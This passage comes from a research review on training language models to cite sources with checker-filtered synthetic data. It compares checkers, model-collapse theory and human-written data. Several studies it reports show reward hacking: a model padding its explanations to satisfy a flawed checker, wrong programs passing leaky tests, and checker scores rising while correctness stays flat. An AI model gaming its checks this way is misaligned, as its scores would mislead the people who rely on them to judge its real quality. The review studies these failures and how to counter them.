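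They then trained the model with a checker that tested only whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision. That checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three decided the outcome. Citation training would encourage the same padding if it rewarded recall alone. ALCE's precision score, which CaLF also uses in its filter, penalizes unnecessary citations.

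The padding reappeared in repeat runs with other models and software, but the loss was much smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs compared with about 0.22 originally. Random errors sometimes did harm here too. When each cited fact had a 15% chance of being misread, the model ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as low as with the padding.

### Natural errors may not grow

The researchers in these experiments built the faulty checkers themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead used errors that already existed in a set of programming tests. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs every time those programs appear. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained models on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra ones.

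After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks, and the data ruled out a lead of more than about 0.75 points. As in CaLF's checker swap, scores in training were inflated, here by 8.4 points under the original tests. But the share of wrong programs that passed was already at its long-run level in the first steps. Untrained models produced the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected mistakes the models already made instead of teaching them new ways to fool the tests.

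One possible reason the errors did not grow is that correct programs usually pass a few simple tests, so a wrong program that always passes has little advantage over them. Attribution checkers reject many good sentences, which gives unsupported sentences that they consistently accept a larger advantage. The models were also small, at up to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find more ways to exploit the tests.

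Part of this evidence carries over to filtered fine-tuning. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning with scores of 1 and 0 pushes a model in the same direction as fine-tuning on the accepted answers. In both, errors that the checker consistently accepts can stay in the training data permanently, while those it accepts at random mostly don't. But the speed differs, since Egashira and colleagues sampled new answers at each of 500 training steps, while START used three rounds and CaLF at most eight. Fine-tuning on accepted answers also doesn't actively make the rejected ones less likely. START's preference pairs do, so START is the closer match to reinforcement learning.

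### A checker that trains itself

*SEVA* shows how trying to improve the checker between rounds can go wrong. Its 7-billion-parameter checker sorts its own mistakes into six types, such as exaggerated numbers and swapped names. A program then creates new training examples, mostly of the types the checker handles worst. The table shows how many points F1 changed from the starting checker on four sets of claims.

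| Round | ClearFacts | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new rules in the prompt | −0.7 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 2: training on 1,122 examples | +1.3 | +1.6 | −10.2 | +10.9 |
| 3: training on 2,013 examples | 0.0 | +1.2 | −13.8 | +14.3 |
| 4: training on 7,787 examples | −0.1 | +1.5 | −12.4 | +14.9 |

The checker became much better at spotting hallucinations written by language models (HaluEval) and much worse on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Scores on ClearFacts, the paper's main test, hardly changed, so they would not have revealed either shift. Most of the change came in the second round, so it looks more like a single large trade-off than an error that multiplies. The cause is hard to isolate because the rounds used different training methods and the paper has no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

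If a citation system updated its checker this way, each round could fix one blind spot and introduce another. The model would then train on a different mix of errors each time, and its scores under the new checker wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

### What theory predicts

Researchers have studied a related danger called model collapse, in which models get worse by training on their own output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove that an imperfect filter can prevent it. Their theorem concerns a simple classifier that chooses between two labels. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels in the synthetic data, $\phi$ the probability that a correct example passes the filter, and $\psi$ the probability that a wrong one does. With unlimited data, the trained classifier becomes perfect if

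$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and always wrong if $p$ is above this limit. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The opening example passes easily, with $\phi = 0.9$, $\psi = 0.28$ and a limit of 0.76, well above its error rate of 0.5.

Blind spots are still a concern because the theorem describes the filter by its average error rates and covers only one round of training. A simple classifier fits one rule to all its examples, so a correct majority can outweigh the errors. A language model can learn a separate pattern for each kind of sentence, so it can learn the errors in a blind spot, where every accepted example is wrong.

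A more capable model is not always a better filter. Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on news summaries, where Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was hardly better than chance at selecting from Llama-2's summaries. Llama-2's own selections worked better.

For repeated training, the closest theory comes from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A model estimates some unknown numbers $\theta^*$, generates data from its estimate, filters the data and estimates again. The filter favours data that fit its own belief $\theta_c$. Let $e_k$ be the average squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. Then

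$$e_k \le \rho^{2k}\,e_0 + \text{sampling noise},$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The distance to the filter's belief shrinks every round, and the noise vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter filter speeds this up but doesn't change the destination. If the filter is slightly biased, the estimate can improve at first, while filtering reduces its random error, and then stall or get worse as it approaches the wrong value.

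The opening example has the same rise and fall but ends much worse. A small bias in the regression's filter leaves a small final error, whereas the errors missed through the example's 5% blind spot eventually take over completely because nothing limits them. Actual citation training could behave like either, and three to eight rounds are too few to tell which.

Yi and colleagues also ran experiments outside the regression. An image model that began with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a good filter kept the most realistic tenth of its output. With weaker filters, it stopped improving early or got worse. Over 15 rounds, a small language model's news summaries improved at first and then levelled off. The filter in that test compared them with summaries written by people, so the result supports repeated filtering with good information but provides little evidence about a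 biased checker.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The easiest precaution is to compute the final scores with a different checker from the one used in training, as CaLF and Self-RAG do. This doesn't prevent a blind spot from growing, but it can reveal one if the two checkers don't share it. In CaLF's checker swap, using TRUE for both training and final scoring raised the score by an apparent eight points, which shows that the choice of checker matters.

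Using several checkers to select the data could shrink the blind spot. SynSciQA already requires two entailment models to agree, though nobody has tested whether this slows the growth of errors over repeated rounds. Suppose a second checker shares half of the first one's blind spot, catches 80% of the sentences in the other half and, independently of the first, passes 90% of supported sentences. After three rounds, the blind spot would reach 9%, compared with 12% for one checker. After eight rounds, it would reach 21%, compared with 19% for one checker, because two checkers together also reject more supported sentences. A second checker therefore helps only to the extent that its blind spot differs from the first one's.

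Training could also alternate between checkers from one round to the next. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting scores in this way to keep a model's output varied, but the effect on false citations is unknown. In the simple arithmetic, two rounds with alternating checkers have the same effect on the shares as one round with both.

The evidence for human audits is stronger, especially for audits done before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and found where the original tests accepted programs that the extra tests rejected. This predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Arunkumar and colleagues tested each checker on prepared pairs of good and bad explanations and recorded how often it preferred the worse one. That rate, together with whether the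 checker was too generous or too strict, largely predicted what kind of problem training would cause. One language model preferred the worse explanation in only 9% of pairs, and it caused no measurable harm when it served as the checker.

They recommend erring toward a strict checker, since generous ones did more damage at the same rate of wrong preferences. With repeated filtering, though, a stricter checker helps if it closes the blind spot, but makes the blind spot grow faster if it only rejects more good sentences.

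A human audit after every round would directly test whether errors compound. START's and CaLF's raters judged only finished models. People would need to read about 250 sentences from each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in blind-spot sentences from 5% to 12%. The errors should also become easier to recognise, because in the example more than 90% of those left after three rounds are of the same kind.

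Egashira and colleagues also put correct labels back into training by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but when training was heading for collapse, they needed it at every second step. The models usually kept the habits that the faulty checker had rewarded and learned to combine them with correct answers.

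Fresh real data works in a similar way. In the opening example, the blind spot eventually shrinks if people have verified a fixed share of each round's training sentences and that share is larger than the 10% of good sentences that the checker wrongly rejects. If people have verified 20%, the blind spot peaks at just below 7% of all sentences, but if they have verified only 5%, it still grows to about half. CaLF adds its four original examples in every round, which is probably far too few to have this effect.

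*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), a study of model collapse, found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety in a model's output but didn't stop it. This result is less encouraging than the calculation but doesn't contradict it, because it concerns how similar the outputs became, not how many were false.

Stopping early takes no extra work, and most of the gains come in the early rounds. In the example, true support peaks after three rounds and falls by less than two points over the next two. Stopping START after the second round would have lowered its final citation F1 only slightly on ASQA and ELI5. On StrategyQA, it would have lowered citation F1 by 5.2 points but avoided a 3.1-point drop in correctness.

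CaLF stops training when the pass rate no longer improves. In the example, that would be too late, because the pass rate keeps rising after true support has begun to fall. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar problem without any training between rounds. A model repeatedly revised its solutions to hard mathematics and science problems using a checker's feedback. The checker's scores rose from round to round while the share of correct solutions stayed flat.

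They addressed this by training a better checker. They showed a copy of the checker the correct solution, which made mistakes easier to find, and trained the original to give the same feedback without seeing that solution. At the same acceptance rate, solutions the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. Citation researchers could try something similar with synthetic documents whose evidence is known in advance, such as those used to train MiniCheck.

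## Synthetic data compared with human demonstrations and prompting

Training answers could come from people instead of models. This would keep an automatic checker's blind spots out of the data, but it costs far more, and people make mistakes too. Prompting, by contrast, needs no training data.

### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison of human and synthetic data would use the same base model, questions and retrieved passages for both. Trained writers would write cited answers from the passages. A model would do the same, and a checker would filter its answers. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy of the base model on each set of answers, with identical settings. People who don't know which copy wrote which answer would rate the two copies' answers to new questions, both for usefulness and for how well the cited passages support them.

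The two sides should also have equal budgets, measured in either examples or money. Comparing equal numbers of examples tests their quality, but synthetic data has a huge advantage in quantity when both sides spend the same amount. Yehudai and colleagues put the price of a model-written example at two to four cents, compared with about $4.45 for an expert to write one question. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 2,200 human examples or at least 250,000 synthetic ones before filtering.

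Human rating is expensive even when a model writes the answers. Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 4,532 cited answers for *HAGRID* and hired four annotators to judge them. The annotation took about 1,400 hours at $15.20 an hour, roughly $21,000, and the budget covered citation checks for only 1,911 of the answers.

The experiments with Genie, START, CaLF and WebCiteS all resemble the fair test, but each misses at least one of its conditions.

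### Genie: same model, different data

The experiment by Yehudai and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of synthetic data with human demonstrations for training models to cite. They fine-tuned the same models with the same settings on either human answers or synthetic answers from their Genie method. The answers have no citation markers, so the experiment tests whether a model stays faithful to the passages it is given, which is only part of citing well.

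The table gives results for Flan-xl, a Google model. Similarity measures word overlap with a human reference answer. The preference scores come from a model trained to predict which answers people like, and the support scores come from TRUE.

| Test set and training data | Similarity | Predicted preference | Words found in the passages | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, human answers | 31.4 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
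| ASQA, synthetic answers | 27.0 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| ELI5, human answers | 13.1 | 11.3 | 29.0 | 5.6 |
| ELI5, synthetic answers | 13.1 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 52.8 |

TRUE and the preference model were both used to filter the synthetic data, so the second and fourth columns are biased towards it. Synthetic data also does much better on the share of words found in the passages, which doesn't depend on either filter.

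The human data is the larger problem. Reddit users wrote the ELI5 answers without seeing the passages, because researchers retrieved those afterwards, and ASQA's passages come from a similar search. The human reference answers get a TRUE support score of only 25.3 on ASQA and 2.7 on ELI5. A model that imitates them learns to write things its passages don't contain. People who wrote from the passages might have produced much better training data.

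The quality of the human writing also matters. Paid writers wrote ASQA's answers with some care, and a model trained on them did better on ELI5 than one trained on ELI5's Reddit answers. Its predicted preference was 24.4, slightly above the 22.7 of a model trained on synthetic data, but its support score was lower, at 34.3.

Yehudai and colleagues write that each training set had 10,000 examples, but ASQA contains only 6,316, including those reserved for testing. The synthetic set modelled on ASQA has 6,140, so the two training sets may still have been about equal in size. Nobody rated the trained models' answers by hand.

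### START against APO

Huang and colleagues compare START with APO, which they describe as starting from human-labelled data. START has a higher citation F1 on ASQA (80.0 against 71.2), but APO's answers contain more of the expected claims on ELI5 (13.5% against 9.6%).

The "human-labelled" answers that APO trains on began as model output. According to *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, APO's first stage fine-tunes Llama-2-13B on 6,330 cited answers from three collections. AI search engines generated 3,508 of them, and people then checked the citations. Another 906 come from ExpertQA, where specialists revised answers from models. The other 1,916 are GPT-3.5's answers from HAGRID. APO took 1,301 of these from HAGRID's training set, where people had checked the citations in only 754 answers, so for more than 500 of them, no one had checked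 whether the cited sources supported the answer.

APO's second stage is almost entirely synthetic. It trains on 95,263 preference pairs in which models wrote both the good sentence and the bad one. The bad sentences have flaws such as an invented fact or a missing key point. The full systems therefore differ in much more than the source of their first examples, so the scores from fine-tuning alone are more informative. All the models in this table started from Llama-2-13B.

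| Training | ASQA F1 | ELI5 F1 | StrategyQA F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO, first stage only | 63.5 | 18.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| START without preference pairs | 57.0 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 11.9 |
| Student of Llama-3-70B | 56.9 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 41.1 | 12.9 |
| Student of Mixtral | 64.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 40.3 | 13.8 |
| APO, both stages | 71.2 | 25.2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 13.5 |
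| START, complete | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 44.2 | 9.6 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the first three rows have almost the same citation F1, with 37.4 for training on answers that people had mostly checked, 38.4 for answers that the model wrote itself and 37.7 for answers from a larger model. The student of Mixtral did better, at 47.3. START's lead over APO comes from the preference pairs, which are synthetic in both systems, so it is weak evidence about the value of human labels.

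The comparison has other flaws, some favoring START and others APO. START benefits from having TRUE as both filter and scorer, while APO used a Self-RAG model to judge its pairs. But APO also gives uncited sentences the citations from the next cited sentence, which can raise its recall. Its preference pairs include 2,333 questions from ASQA's training set, and without them its F1 on ASQA falls to 69.4. Huang and colleagues copied APO's scores from the earlier paper, and their human raters didn't see any of APO's answers.

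One experiment in the APO paper adds synthetic examples to the human-labelled ones within a single setup. After the first stage, the model trained further on only the good sentences from the synthetic pairs. Citation F1 rose from 18.2 to 32.5 on ELI5 but fell from 63.5 to 61.4 on ASQA. Correctness fell from 13.0 to 10.6 on ELI5 and from 36.6 to 29.0 on ASQA. The synthetic examples were single sentences rather than whole answers, which may be why the model left out so much.

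### CaLF: four examples against 335

Aly and colleagues compared CaLF with ordinary fine-tuning on 335 examples from HAGRID. They say GPT-4 generated the examples, but Kamalloo and colleagues, who created HAGRID, used GPT-3.5. The table gives MistralOrca-7B's citation F1 on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on. "The other dataset" means ELI5 in the ASQA column and ASQA in the ELI5 column.

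| Training | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| 335 HAGRID answers | 51.3 | 32.3 |
| Four human-written answers from the other dataset | 71.7 | 40.4 |
| CaLF, starting from four HAGRID answers | 80.0 | 54.6 |
| CaLF, starting from four answers from the other dataset | 79.5 | 57.3 |

A model wrote HAGRID's answers, so CaLF's 28.7-point lead over fine-tuning on HAGRID doesn't show that synthetic data is better than human writing. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the model cited better with four human-written examples than with 335 model-written ones.

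HAGRID's answers have two weaknesses that could explain this. Annotators found full support for only 73% of the training answers they checked. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers from only relevant passages, about three per question, so training on them doesn't teach a model to ignore irrelevant ones. But the 71.7 may be partly due to luck, since it is well above 62.6, the average of three runs trained on four of ASQA's own examples.

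Human ratings of support can be questionable too. In one HAGRID example, GPT-3.5 called *Patternmaster* the first instalment in Octavia Butler's Patternist series. According to the cited passage, the novel was published first but comes last in the story's chronology. The annotators accepted the citation, although "first instalment" could easily lead a reader to conclude that the story begins with this novel.

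The four examples also account for much of CaLF's advantage over prompting. Across three models and two datasets, average citation F1 was 38.1 with prompting, 56.8 after fine-tuning on the four examples, and 72.3 with CaLF, so more than half of the gain came before any synthetic data was used. Without Mistral-Instruct, which hardly cited when prompted, the averages were 46.8, 56.0 and 72.9, and the four examples provided about a third of the gain.

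CaLF clearly improves on training with only a tiny set of human-written answers. Aly and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning would need far more annotated data to match CaLF, but they didn't measure how much. Fine-tuning on 50, 200 and 1,000 human-written answers to the same questions would show how many are needed.

### WebCiteS: people as editors

*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a Chinese collection of about 7,000 cited summaries of search results. Annotators first picked out the useful information in five short web page extracts. ChatGPT, later joined by a smaller model, drafted summaries from that information. An annotator then chose the better draft, corrected it and added the citations. The edits changed an average of 74 characters in summaries averaging 167, so people contributed a good deal to the wording as well as the citations.

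The next table compares one-example prompting with fine-tuning on these summaries. Claim recall is the share of claims in the human-edited summary that also appear in the model's summary.

| Model | Citation F1, prompted | Citation F1, tuned | Claim recall, prompted | Claim recall, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 8.4 | 74.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 54.1 | 76.1 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
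| Baichuan2-7B | 18.6 | 67.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 47.4 | 69.8 | 49.6 | 42.1 |
| ChatGPT | 67.8 | – | 56.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | – | 65.8 | – |

The entailment model that computed these scores was not used to make the data, so the gains can't be explained by using the same model for both. It classified 81.3% of the best tuned model's sentences as fully supported by their citations, compared with about 87% of those in the human-edited summaries.

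The two models that already cited fairly well when prompted lost content after tuning. ChatGLM3's summaries shrank from 252 characters to 163, and Baichuan2-13B's from 200 to 132. The synthetic methods have a similar weakness on ELI5, but people edited the training data for these two models, and no checker filtered it. A loss of content therefore doesn't by itself show that a checker has distorted the training, since models may just learn the length of their examples.

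Tuning on human-edited data also didn't prepare the models well for longer texts. When Deng and colleagues replaced the extracts with full web pages, cut into numbered pieces, the tuned ChatGLM3's score fell from 76.1 to 51.9, while prompted ChatGPT's fell only from 67.8 to 58.2 and was now the higher of the two. The annotators had cited only the short extracts, so the model was probably never tuned on long pages.

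WebCiteS has no synthetic version to compare with, but researchers could make one from its model-written drafts by having a checker add the citations. They could then train one model on this version and another on the final summaries, and measure how much the human editing improves the trained model. This may be more useful than comparing synthetic data with human data, since models wrote at least the first draft of most of the "human" data in these studies.

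### Beating human writers

A model can write better answers than people even if people supplied all the cited examples it was trained on. WebGPT was trained on human demonstrations, and raters preferred its answers to its demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues point out that imitation alone would not normally raise this figure above 50%. WebGPT also used a model of human preferences to choose the best of 64 answers, and raters preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. This is good evidence for learning from human comparisons, but it is not evidence for or against synthetic demonstrations.

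WebGLM learned from model-written answers. Liu and colleagues report that people rated it above the WebGPT model of similar size and about level with one 17 times larger. These results don't isolate the effect of synthetic data, because WebGLM also had a different base model, search system and method for choosing among its answers, which it learned from upvotes on question-and-answer forums.

### Which statements do people want cited?

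A checker that tests only whether passages support an answer's sentences doesn't measure whether a reader wants a citation. Suppose an answer has one sentence calling the Eiffel Tower a famous landmark and another giving its weight as 10,100 tonnes. If passages support both sentences, citing either one earns the same credit. Many readers would want a source only for the weight, but leaving the first sentence uncited lowers ALCE's citation recall. START rejects any answer with an uncited sentence, so a model can only learn from its training data to cite everything.

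Human data can show which sentences need citations. The WebCiteS annotators cited the sentences that needed evidence and usually left introductions and conclusions alone. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. They had 2,596 pairs after removing broken sentences, and then gave 11 language models the same choice.

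People most often wanted citations for medical statements, which they chose 76% of the time over vaguely worded ones. The best model, from DeepSeek, agreed with the human choice in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in about 61%. The next table shows how often people and some of the models chose three types of sentence over the alternative.

| Judge | Contains a number | Names a person | Tagged "citation needed" on Wikipedia |
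|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 48.5% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 70B | 57.7% | 41.3% | 74.8% |

Ando and Harada suspect that models learned the habits of Wikipedia's editors from training text, which would explain the last column, but the study didn't test this.

Preference training on half of the human choices raised agreement with the other half for three of five models, by a relative 9% to 12%. Agreement fell slightly for the other two, including Llama 70B. Only one person judged each pair, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. If two people often disagree about which sentence needs a source, no model could get far above 63%. The sentences are also unusual because Wikipedia's editors had tagged every one for some fault.

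A training filter could use a model trained on such data to predict which sentences in an answer people want cited, and the checker could then judge only those sentences. Training the model would require a few thousand human choices between sentences, which are much cheaper to collect than full cited answers.

### How much training adds to prompting

The table lists the gains in citation F1 on ASQA, ordered by prompted score. Some values are calculated from the recall and precision given earlier. The prompted score for START, APO and AGREE with Llama is the one Gao and colleagues published for the chat version of Llama-2-13B.

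| Method | Model | Prompted | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | Llama-2-7B | 17.6 | 73.6 | 56.0 |
| CaLF | Mistral-Instruct-7B | 22.3 | 76.2 | 53.9 |
| Self-RAG | Llama-2-13B | 25.6 | 70.8 | 45.2 |
| START | Llama-2-13B | 38.9 | 80.0 | 41.1 |
| APO | Llama-2-13B | 38.9 | 71.2 | 32.3 |
| AGREE, tuning only | Llama-2-13B-chat | 38.9 | 52.6 | 13.7 |
| AGREE, tuning only | text-bison | 48.5 | 68.1 | 19.6 |
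| CaLF | Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.9 | 70.4 | 20.5 |
| CaLF | MistralOrca-7B | 55.6 | 81.5 | 25.9 |
| C2-Cite | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.9 | 75.3 | 17.4 |

Training raises the score in every row, most of all for models that barely cited when prompted. Where the prompted score is above 45, training adds 17 to 26 points. That is still a large improvement, and it is probably a better guide to how much training would help a model that follows instructions well.

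As with AGREE, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Measured against the 55.8 that APO reports for the chat version of Llama-2-13B, START's gain would be 24 points and APO's would be 15.

More capable models did not always cite better in 2023. Aly and colleagues list citation F1 scores of 71.9 for prompted GPT-4 and 73.1 for ChatGPT on ASQA. On ELI5, GPT-4 scored 46.9 and ChatGPT 50.5, although GPT-4 gave more of the expected claims. The best of the trained 7-billion-parameter models scored higher than both.

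That lead may not hold against the frontier models of 2026, which are far more capable. More recent evidence comes from harder tasks than answering from a handful of passages. In a 2026 test by Onweller and colleagues, described by Leung and colleagues, 14 language models searched the web and wrote long cited reports. As the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42%. Longer research also gives a model more sources to confuse, so the drop doesn't measure citation skill alone. But it suggests that prompted models still have much room to improve on long reports, for which ALCE's short answers offer little practice.

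The effects of prompting alone are also becoming harder to separate from those of training. Leung and colleagues describe accurate citation as an active target of reinforcement learning, and Ando and Harada suspect that GPT-5 and Claude make near-human choices on sentences with numbers because they were deliberately trained to. A developer who only prompts such a model may still be relying on its maker's citation training, possibly on synthetic data.
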